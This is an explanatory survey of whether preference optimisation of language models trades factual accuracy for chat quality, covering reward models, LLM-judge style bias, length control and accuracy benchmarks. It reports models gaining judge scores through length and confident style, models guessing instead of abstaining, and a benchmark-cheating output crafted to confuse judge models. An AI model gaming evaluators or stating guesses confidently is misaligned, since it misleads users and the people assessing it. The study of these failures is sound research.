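# Factual accuracy and chat quality under preference optimisation of language models

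## What preference optimisation is and what might be traded away

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make it more likely to write answers like the better ones. By this stage, the model has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and has usually been trained to imitate good answers.

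Preference optimisation can have a large effect on open-ended chat. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The share of prompts on which a judge preferred the Llama model's answer, adjusted for length, rose from 26.0% before their training to 44.7% after it.

Preferring an answer doesn't require checking its facts, though. A fluent answer with a wrong date can be preferred to a dull answer with the right one, and training on that comparison may make the model more likely to produce the wrong date as well as the fluent prose. This raises the worry that models gain chat quality but lose factual accuracy. Whether they do depends a good deal on the training method and on how one defines accuracy.

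### How a language model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

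log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y₁ and y₂ are its first two tokens, and π is the model's probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36, and its log probability is about −1.02, or −0.34 per token. No token can have a probability above 1, so adding tokens never raises the log probability, and long answers tend to have lower log probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

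The probability a language model assigns to a text measures how likely the model is to write it, not how likely the text is to be true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should represent the misconception in some way, but it should not assert it in half of its answers about the subject.

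Most of what a model can state about the world comes from the first stage of training, pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives an example of a model's output after this stage. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then ran on through state governors, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, which made the text useless as a reply.

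In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers, using the same loss as in pretraining but applying it only to the tokens of the answer. Preference optimisation usually follows SFT, when the model has already learned most of its facts. It can therefore reduce the model's factual accuracy even when nobody sets out to teach the model anything false.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

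A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other rejected. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model writes both answers and a person picks one. Often no person takes part. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues had the model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a second model, and kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected.

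Preference comparisons suit tasks that have no right answer. Lambert contrasts choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can only say which is nicer, with asking who is president of the United States, which has one right answer. In preference data, there is no distinction between these two kinds of prompt.

To learn from the pairs, researchers need a link between a judge's choices and some underlying measure of quality. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a score, its reward r, and that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function σ of the gap between their rewards:

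P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the judge prefers A 73% of the time. The chance is 50% with no gap and 95% with a gap of 3.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The comparisons therefore carry no information about whether either answer is good in absolute terms. If both answers in a pair contain false claims, one of them still becomes the chosen answer. The difference also combines accuracy, tone, length and layout into a single number, so it doesn't show the reason for a choice.

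A reward model is a language model that developers have refitted to output this number. They train it by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over many pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The reward model can then score answers that no judge has compared, which makes it useful for further training, but it can misjudge unfamiliar text.

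### The reference model and the main training methods

If developers simply pushed a model towards high rewards, it could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the trained model for moving away from it. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the log probability the trained model assigns to an answer minus the log probability the reference model assigns to it, averaged over answers sampled from the trained model. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. If the two models agree exactly, it is zero.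 The constant β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers. If the penalty also protects factual accuracy, it does so at most as a by-product. It is applied to the prompts used in training, and a question about a minor composer may resemble none of them.

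Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, which may come from other models. In online training, the model writes new answers as it changes, which are then scored. The difference matters for factual accuracy because offline answers can contain claims the model would never have produced by itself, whereas online training can only make the model more or less likely to write things it already writes at least occasionally.

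Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measuring both against the reference model. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and trains the chosen answer's average log probability per token to exceed the rejected one's by a target margin. Policy-gradient methods, chiefly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sample answers from the model, score them, and raise the probability of those that score well. The score can come from a check on whether the final answer is correct instead of from anyone's preferences. In their standard forms, DPO and SimPO are offline, while PPO and GRPO are online.

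### Four meanings of factual accuracy

Researchers use "factual accuracy" and "hallucination" to mean several things. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws one fairly clear distinction, between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from a document or instruction in the prompt. The suspected trade-off with chat quality concerns factuality, which researchers measure in at least four ways.

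**Retained knowledge** is what the model still answers correctly when it must give an answer. In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If it answers "Blur" instead of "Oasis", it may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it and failed to recall it. To tell these apart, the study tested whether 13 models could complete the fact when given the source text that precedes it, then asked about the same fact in four differently worded questions, two of them with the relation reversed. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could complete 95–98% of the facts from the preceding text, but without written-out reasoning they failed to reliably recall 25–33% of the facts. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model never stored the fact.

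**Choosing the true option** is easier for the model than writing the answer, because the correct answer is already among the options. The tester offers Oasis and three other bands, and either has the model name one or compares the log probabilities it assigns to them. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder than direct ones when models had to write the answer, but no harder in multiple choice. Training could therefore worsen a model's written answers without lowering its multiple-choice score.

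Neither test is much use for a biography of the band's singer. The usual measure here is **factual precision**, the share of checkable claims in an answer that evidence supports. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten has a precision of 90%, and so does one with 45 out of 50, although it contains five false claims instead of one. An answer that states only two safe facts scores 100%.

Another behaviour to consider is **abstention**, which means saying "I don't know" instead of answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model may never have learned the date, but its main mistake was guessing instead of abstaining.

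The same training can raise some of these measures and lower others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports an early example in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made preference training well known. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper also reports an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks. Kalai and colleagues count DPO among the methods that have reduced some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories. Preference optimisation therefore does not lower factual accuracy on every measure, and a claim that it helps or harms "factuality" is hard to interpret unless the measure is known.

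### Three ways accuracy could fall

**Forgetting** means that the model can no longer answer a question it could answer before training. The natural test is to ask the model the same questions before and after training, and require an answer each time. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines forgetting as the reference model's average score on a set of general benchmarks minus the trained model's. This definition is convenient but coarse, since a positive value could reflect lost facts, weaker reasoning or a change in answer format. It also cannot distinguish lost facts from facts that have become harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but could not recall directly, so a retest with reasoning would help distinguish the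 two.

One remedy is to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting of earlier tasks, though this result concerns skills in general more than individual facts. Another remedy is to mix ordinary pretraining text into the later training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT to repair the model's losses on public benchmarks.

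A model can also state more falsehoods without forgetting anything, because it now writes longer or more confident answers. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies and varied only the requested length. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the long biography has nearly five times as many true claims as the short one and more than eight times as many false ones. Early errors did not seem to cause later ones, since planting a mistake in the first sentence left the rest of the biography about as accurate as before. The researchers attribute the drop in precision to the model running out of facts it has learned reliably and filling the remaining space with less reliable ones. Forgetting cannot be the cause, because no training took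 place between the short and long biographies.

The effect of confidence is harder to isolate. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.182 to 0.238, and also raised the rate in two of Google's Gemma models. The paper attributes this to preference data that reward fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct. This is plausible, but forgetting would also raise the rate, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the rates alone. A better test would count supported and unsupported claims in answers of matched length, then compare the result with accuracy on short questions about the same facts. If the short answers are still accurate, more pretraining text will help little. Developers would need to change which answers the comparisons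 favour, by controlling for length or penalising factual errors.

A model can raise its accuracy score by abstaining less, even if its knowledge has not changed. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. After training, it guesses at those 30 and gets 5 right. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but its wrong answers rise from 10 to 35. Only a test that reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately will show this change.

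The clearest demonstration comes from training on correctness instead of preferences. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four open models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so admitting ignorance received the same reward as a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B declined only 1% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, it declined 94%, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 90% to 88%. However, it is easier to teach a model to decline questions that nobody can answer than questions that have an answer it doesn't know.

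Kalai and colleagues propose scoring with a stated confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so if a model is right with probability p, answering earns an expected p − 3(1 − p) points, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. (Their paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but the formula yields 3.) The scheme assumes that the model's confidence tracks its chance of being right, so it does nothing about misconceptions that the model repeats with full confidence.

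Rewarding abstention directly can also make a model abstain too often. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions cut the wrong answers of Qwen-3-4B-Instruct from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model abstained on 41% of questions. The same reward made a smaller model, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the models said "I don't know" so rarely before training that there was almost nothing to reinforce.

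## What judges reward, in training data and in chat benchmarks

Researchers need a judge to choose the better answer in each preference pair and, after training, a judge to decide whether the model has improved. In research on open models, both judges are usually language models. If both score tidy, confident answers too highly, training will make answers tidier and more confident, and benchmark scores will rise whether or not the answers are more accurate.

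Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, where clear formatting adds 1 point to an answer's reward and a factual error subtracts 0.3. Training on these choices produces a model whose answers are better formatted but contain one more error each. Their reward is 0.7 higher, so the same judge prefers them to the old answers 67% of the time. A judge who subtracted 1.5 points for the error would instead prefer the old answers 62% of the time.

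### How a scoring model labels the training pairs

Meng and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and had the model write five answers to each. They used PairRM, a small model built to compare two answers, to pick the best and worst. They later switched to ArmoRM, a stronger reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and got clearly better chat results. When they started from models without chat training, they used UltraFeedback's own pairs, which are based on GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers in most of the benchmarks.

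This procedure has no step for looking anything up. It also discards how far apart two scores are, so an answer becomes the chosen one whether it scores slightly higher or much higher.

That doesn't by itself teach a model falsehoods. If three of the five answers give the right date, two give a wrong one, and the scorer ignores dates, the best answer will have the right date and the worst a wrong one in 30% of cases. The reverse will happen in another 30%, so the two effects roughly cancel. Training does harm only if false claims are more common in the kind of answer the scorer favours. This could happen if the scorer favours long answers, which usually contain more false claims, or confident ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* gives the example of a rater who prefers a sentence praising Sydney as Australia's capital and "most iconic city" to the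 bare, correct answer "Canberra". Researchers can relabel such pairs if they find them.

### How much human raters notice errors

Human labels don't guarantee accuracy either. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most of them written by language models. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression estimating how much each kind of error lowered the rating, refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors also lowered the rating, but by much less.

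One reason may be that the raters missed most of the factual errors. In a second experiment, with 1,500 answers, the researchers added hidden instructions that made the models sound cautious or assertive. They also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the raters and the researchers each found a factual error.

| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
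|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found more errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between their error rates, 20.3% for cautious answers and 24.6% for assertive ones, is two or three answers and could easily be chance. The difference between the researchers and the crowdworkers is much too large to be chance. In assertive answers, the researchers found errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

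The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error. They probably didn't look up much. The raters who only judged overall quality earned half as much per pair, and nobody asked them to check anything.

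Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This may not be pure bias, since good answers may sound assertive because they are good. When Hosking and colleagues had raters look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores followed those errors more closely. Developers who want preference labels to reflect accuracy could therefore ask raters to check facts before scoring, and pay for the time it takes.

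These answers came from 2023 models, but experiments with newer systems suggest the same. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and the first group rated the chatbot as more informative. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was wrong. Neither experiment asked people to choose between two answers, so the evidence on preference labels is indirect.

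### How much reward models notice errors

Reward models learn from comparisons like these, so they are likely to pick up some of the same biases. In *RM-Bench*, for example, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter reward model a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, which it scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised the score to 4.66. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring answer would choose this longer, false version.

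Their benchmark repeats this kind of comparison across chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect answers. For the chat questions, which test factual accuracy, the researchers had it insert errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. The researchers then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The reward model passes a comparison if it gives the correct answer the higher score.

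Of the nearly 40 reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score. It passed 89.0% of comparisons when the correct answer was more elaborately styled, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the incorrect answer was more elaborately styled. Guessing would pass 50%. These figures are averages over four subjects, including chat. The model's scores on the other three imply that it passed at most about 40% of the chat comparisons in the last condition.

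The middle figure is good evidence that reward models reward accuracy when the answers match in style. It may understate the effect, because the detailed incorrect chat answers averaged 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, which gave the incorrect answers some advantage in length.

A preference for elaborate answers is common but not inevitable, and the bias can also run the other way. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that the researchers used as a reward model, passed 57.5% of comparisons when the correct answer was more elaborate and 69.4% when the incorrect answer was. It also had the best chat score among the 20 models with the highest averages.

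Scoring correctness separately may not solve the problem, because a score labelled "correctness" doesn't necessarily measure it. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. When Liu and colleagues plotted the two, the correctness score separated good answers from bad ones on safety prompts, where the bad answer often contained openly harmful material. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

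A reward model's bias towards elaborate style also seems to pass to the models trained on it. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the chat models trained on them using PPO. The better a reward model was at judging chat answers when the incorrect one was more elaborate, the less its chat model's benchmark score fell when the researchers controlled for style. This evidence is suggestive at most because it comes from only four reward models.

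### The main chat benchmarks

Researchers usually report chat quality on one or more of four benchmarks. The details for the first three describe the versions Meng and colleagues used, but other versions have different judges.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Who judges | What the judge sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | The model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
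| Arena-Hard | 500, mostly technical | GPT-4 Turbo | The model's answer and one from an early GPT-4 | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, in eight categories | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | One answer at a time | Rating from 1 to 10 |
| Arena | Whatever users type | The users | Answers from two unnamed models | Rating and rank |

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers with those of other models. Language models tend to rate text in their own style more highly, so GPT-4 Turbo may favour its own answers. This tendency may also help a model trained on GPT-4's ratings, if those ratings have moved the model's style towards GPT-4's.

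Arena-Hard includes more precautions. According to *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), the judge first writes its own answer to the question, then reasons through the comparison and gives its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any preference for the answer it reads first. The judge can check the other answers against its own, but if its own answer gets a fact wrong, it may mark down an answer that gets it right.

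MT-Bench rates each answer without comparing it to another, and different models get similar ratings. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with nine methods. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 17.1% for the starting model to 32.1% for the best method, while the MT-Bench ratings from GPT-4 Turbo all fell between 6.2 and 6.6. Most arguments about chat quality therefore rely on the other three benchmarks.

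None of these benchmarks comes with a list of correct answers. Judges can penalise a false claim if they notice it, but the final score doesn't show whether they did.

### How LLM judges weigh errors against style

Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge would rate each answer overall and on correctness, completeness, style, safety and conciseness. They didn't tell the judge how to weigh the five criteria. They then compared the ratings across a range of models, mostly versions of Llama 3 8B, using four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

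| Criterion | Average correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The high correlation for style is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge gave all the ratings for an answer together, so they may all reflect one general impression. Correctness also has a high correlation, because models that write well tend to make fewer mistakes. These correlations can't show what would happen if an answer became less accurate but was otherwise unchanged.

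The researchers tested that directly. They made several versions of their highest-scoring model's answers, each applying one kind of change to every answer, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. For the wrong version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example from something that always holds to something that never does. For the others, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the style while keeping the factual claims.

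| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

The falls are percentages of the original score, so a model with a 40% win rate would drop to about 35% if every answer contained an error, and to below 2% if its tone were sarcastic.

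This is the best evidence here that LLM judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy, though the changes weren't equal in size. Sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one claim in what may have been a long text. A judge could reasonably prefer an answer with nine true claims and one false one to an answer that is rude throughout. The penalty for brevity, almost five times the penalty for the error, is harder to defend. Training against such a judge rewards a model much more for writing at length than for checking its facts.

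The judge penalised the errors somewhat, but the experiment can't show whether it failed to detect some errors or detected them but gave them little weight. A judge with more factual knowledge or access to web search would fix the first problem, while the second calls for different instructions or a separate score for accuracy. The judges in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024. Current models have much more factual knowledge, so they probably miss fewer errors, but they don't necessarily give more weight to the errors they detect.

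### How length control works

LLM judges' preference for long answers was so plain in AlpacaEval that its developers added a correction. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues described it in 2024 in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice on each prompt:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(quality gap + length effect + prompt effect)

The **quality gap** is the part the benchmark is meant to measure. It is a single number for each model, showing how much better or worse the model is than the baseline across all prompts.

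The **length effect** is φ × tanh(d/s), where d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer to the same prompt, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so the tenth extra paragraph adds less than the first. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model.

The **prompt effect** accounts for how hard a prompt is, since a hard prompt may hurt one model more than another. It is the prompt's difficulty, estimated from many models' results, multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the model is to difficulty compared with the baseline.

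After fitting the regression, the developers set the length effect to zero, recalculate the probability of winning for each of the 805 prompts, and average the results. Suppose a model's quality gap is −0.2, its φ is 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. Ignoring the prompt effect, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.41), or 60%. Without the length effect it is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model is favoured only because its answer is longer.

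The correction can be large. Meng and colleagues report that it raises the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote the shortest answers of the leading models they list, from 29.1% to 40.5%. It can also change which training method looks better. When they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), another offline method, beat DPO by 28.8% to 24.9% on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, but DPO led by 26.8% to 23.8% with length control. CPO also had the highest win rate of all the methods on Arena-Hard, where they reported no length-controlled score, so anyone who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen CPO over DPO.

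The regression has no term for headings, bold type, confident wording or flattery, so whatever the judge adds for these stays in the quality gap. When a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's on every prompt, the length effect is also nearly the same everywhere, and the regression can hardly separate it from the quality gap.

A more basic limitation for factual accuracy is that length control changes only the score. A model that has learned to write twice as much, with twice as many false claims, still gives its users all of those claims. The adjusted win rate removes the reward for length but does not penalise the errors. It can also remove deserved credit when an answer is longer because it explains something the baseline left out.

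### Arena votes and style control

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses human judges from the public instead of an LLM. Users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a rating for each model, rather than a reward for each answer.

Arena rankings are based on human votes, so they provide a useful check on results from LLM judges. Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its Arena rank rose from 36th to 25th. People also preferred the new answers, so the improvement was not just a quirk of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, but these results don't show whether the answers were more accurate.

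Users' votes may track accuracy better than an LLM judge does. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that scores on HELM, a set of tests with known answers, had a correlation of 0.68 with Arena ratings but only 0.40 with Arena-Hard scores. Eight models are too few to be sure, but the difference is plausible because some users ask about things they know or try out the code they get, whereas Arena-Hard's judge has only the text to go on.

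Arena's operators have their own correction, called style control. They add the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(rating of A − rating of B + effect of style differences)

The style differences cover length and Markdown features such as headings, lists and bold type. The regression estimates how much each of these sways voters and rates the models as if their answers had the same style. This goes further than AlpacaEval's correction, which covers only length. But the regression doesn't measure how confident an answer sounds, and a confident tone made the crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues overlook errors. If a model learns to state its guesses without hedging, voters may reward it for that, and style control won't correct for it.

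A statistical adjustment also can't correct the scores of a judge that has been fooled. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "model" that returned the same text whatever the prompt. The text answered nothing, but its layout imitated the judge's instructions to confuse it about what it was comparing. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and a rating of 9.55 on MT-Bench. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such a trick, and a careful developer would notice it at once by reading a few answers. But the attack shows that answers with no correct content can get very high scores.

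### When chat scores rise and knowledge falls

If judges reward style much more than accuracy, some models should score better on chat benchmarks but worse on questions with known answers. Feuer and colleagues found this in all three comparisons they report in detail. They compared three versions of Llama 3 8B, each with supervised fine-tuning on a different dataset, with versions that also had DPO training on UltraFeedback. Their knowledge score is the average accuracy over a collection of existing tests.

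| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge score before and after DPO | Arena-Hard score before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The losses are small, at 4–8% of the starting score, but larger than the margin of error, which was about half a point for each score. The chat gains are much bigger. In the Magpie version, the Arena-Hard score more than doubled while the knowledge score fell by 1.8 points, a loss that the Arena-Hard score alone would not reveal.

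GPT-4 rated the answers in the UltraFeedback training data, and GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, scored Arena-Hard. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write answers that GPT-4 models rate highly. This can't explain all of it, because the trained models also followed instructions better in two of the three cases, on tests with known answers.

The results also don't show that the judges' preferences caused the loss of knowledge. Almost any further training can make a model forget things, and the researchers used the same preference data throughout. They tried other preference methods, and some did better than DPO, notably Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), but none improved on the starting model in every respect. Measuring the labels' effect would require training the same model twice on the same prompts and answers, once with labels from an ordinary judge and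 once with labels from a judge that had checked the facts.

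## How factual accuracy is measured

The knowledge scores that Feuer and colleagues reported are averages over many tests, so they show a drop after DPO but not which tests it came from. Some of the tests only require a model to recognise the right answer in a list, while others require it to write a page on a subject, and every claim is then checked.

### Multiple-choice knowledge

The best-known test of general knowledge is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has about 14,000 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from school geography to professional law. A model's score can depend on whether the tester has it write the letter of its answer or compares the probabilities it assigns to the four letters.

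Because random guessing scores 25%, a fall in score can understate the loss of knowledge. Suppose a model can answer some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. A score of 70% then means that it can answer 60% of the questions, because guessing adds a quarter of the remaining 40%. A score of 67% means that it can answer 56%, so a 3-point fall in score reflects a 4-point fall in knowledge.

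MMLU is good at detecting a broad loss of textbook knowledge, and it has enough questions to keep the margin of error below one point. It can't detect invented facts, because the model only selects from given answers and has no option for "I don't know". It may also miss cases where the model can select a correct answer that it could no longer produce unaided. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores above 90% are close to the ceiling. A harder successor, MMLU-Pro, offers ten options per question, which lowers the score from guessing to 10%.

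### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test the narrower question of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. One of its 817 questions is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, but a model that imitates what people write may answer "arthritis".

Two multiple-choice forms, MC1 and MC2, use the probability the model assigns to each listed answer as a reply to the question. In MC1, one answer is true, and the model passes if it gives that answer the highest probability. In MC2, several answers may be true, and the score is the true answers' share of the total probability. If the true answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and the false ones 0.04 and 0.02, the true answers total 0.04 out of 0.10, so the MC2 score is 40%. The model would fail MC1, because its most probable answer is false.

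Neither MC1 nor MC2 measures what the model would write. The model might never generate any of the listed options, and long options are at a disadvantage. This is a particular concern with preference optimisation, which shifts the probabilities of whole answers and so could change a model's scores without much changing the answers it generates.

In the free-answer form, the model writes a reply and a judge decides whether it is true and whether it is informative. Lin and colleagues used human judges and also fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. OpenAI has since withdrawn those GPT-3 models, so later studies use substitutes, and their scores may not be comparable. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model that gave this reply to every question would score 100% for truthfulness. Researchers therefore often report the share of answers that are both true and informative, but this measure gives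 an admission of ignorance the same score as a false answer.

The most damaging criticism of TruthfulQA concerns its multiple-choice options. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja showed that anyone applying a few simple rules about the options' wording could pick the right one about 80% of the time without seeing the question. A model could learn such patterns and score higher without becoming more truthful. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer to each question.

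The test has other weaknesses. For about half of the set, its creators kept mostly questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so it partly measures the errors of a 2020 model. The answers have been public since 2021 and are probably in pretraining data. With 817 questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way.

Even a perfect version of TruthfulQA would be a poor measure of accuracy on most facts, because it tests popular misconceptions. These usually have well-known corrections, and a model can avoid many of them by becoming more sceptical in general, which won't help it recall a minor composer's birthplace. A model's TruthfulQA score can therefore rise after preference optimisation while its accuracy on ordinary facts falls.

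### Short factual questions

Questions with one short answer test recall more directly. For PopQA, Mallen and colleagues (2023) generated about 14,000 questions from the Wikidata database, such as who directed a given film. They also recorded the number of views each subject's Wikipedia page receives, so a tester can see whether training has mainly reduced the model's recall of rarer facts.

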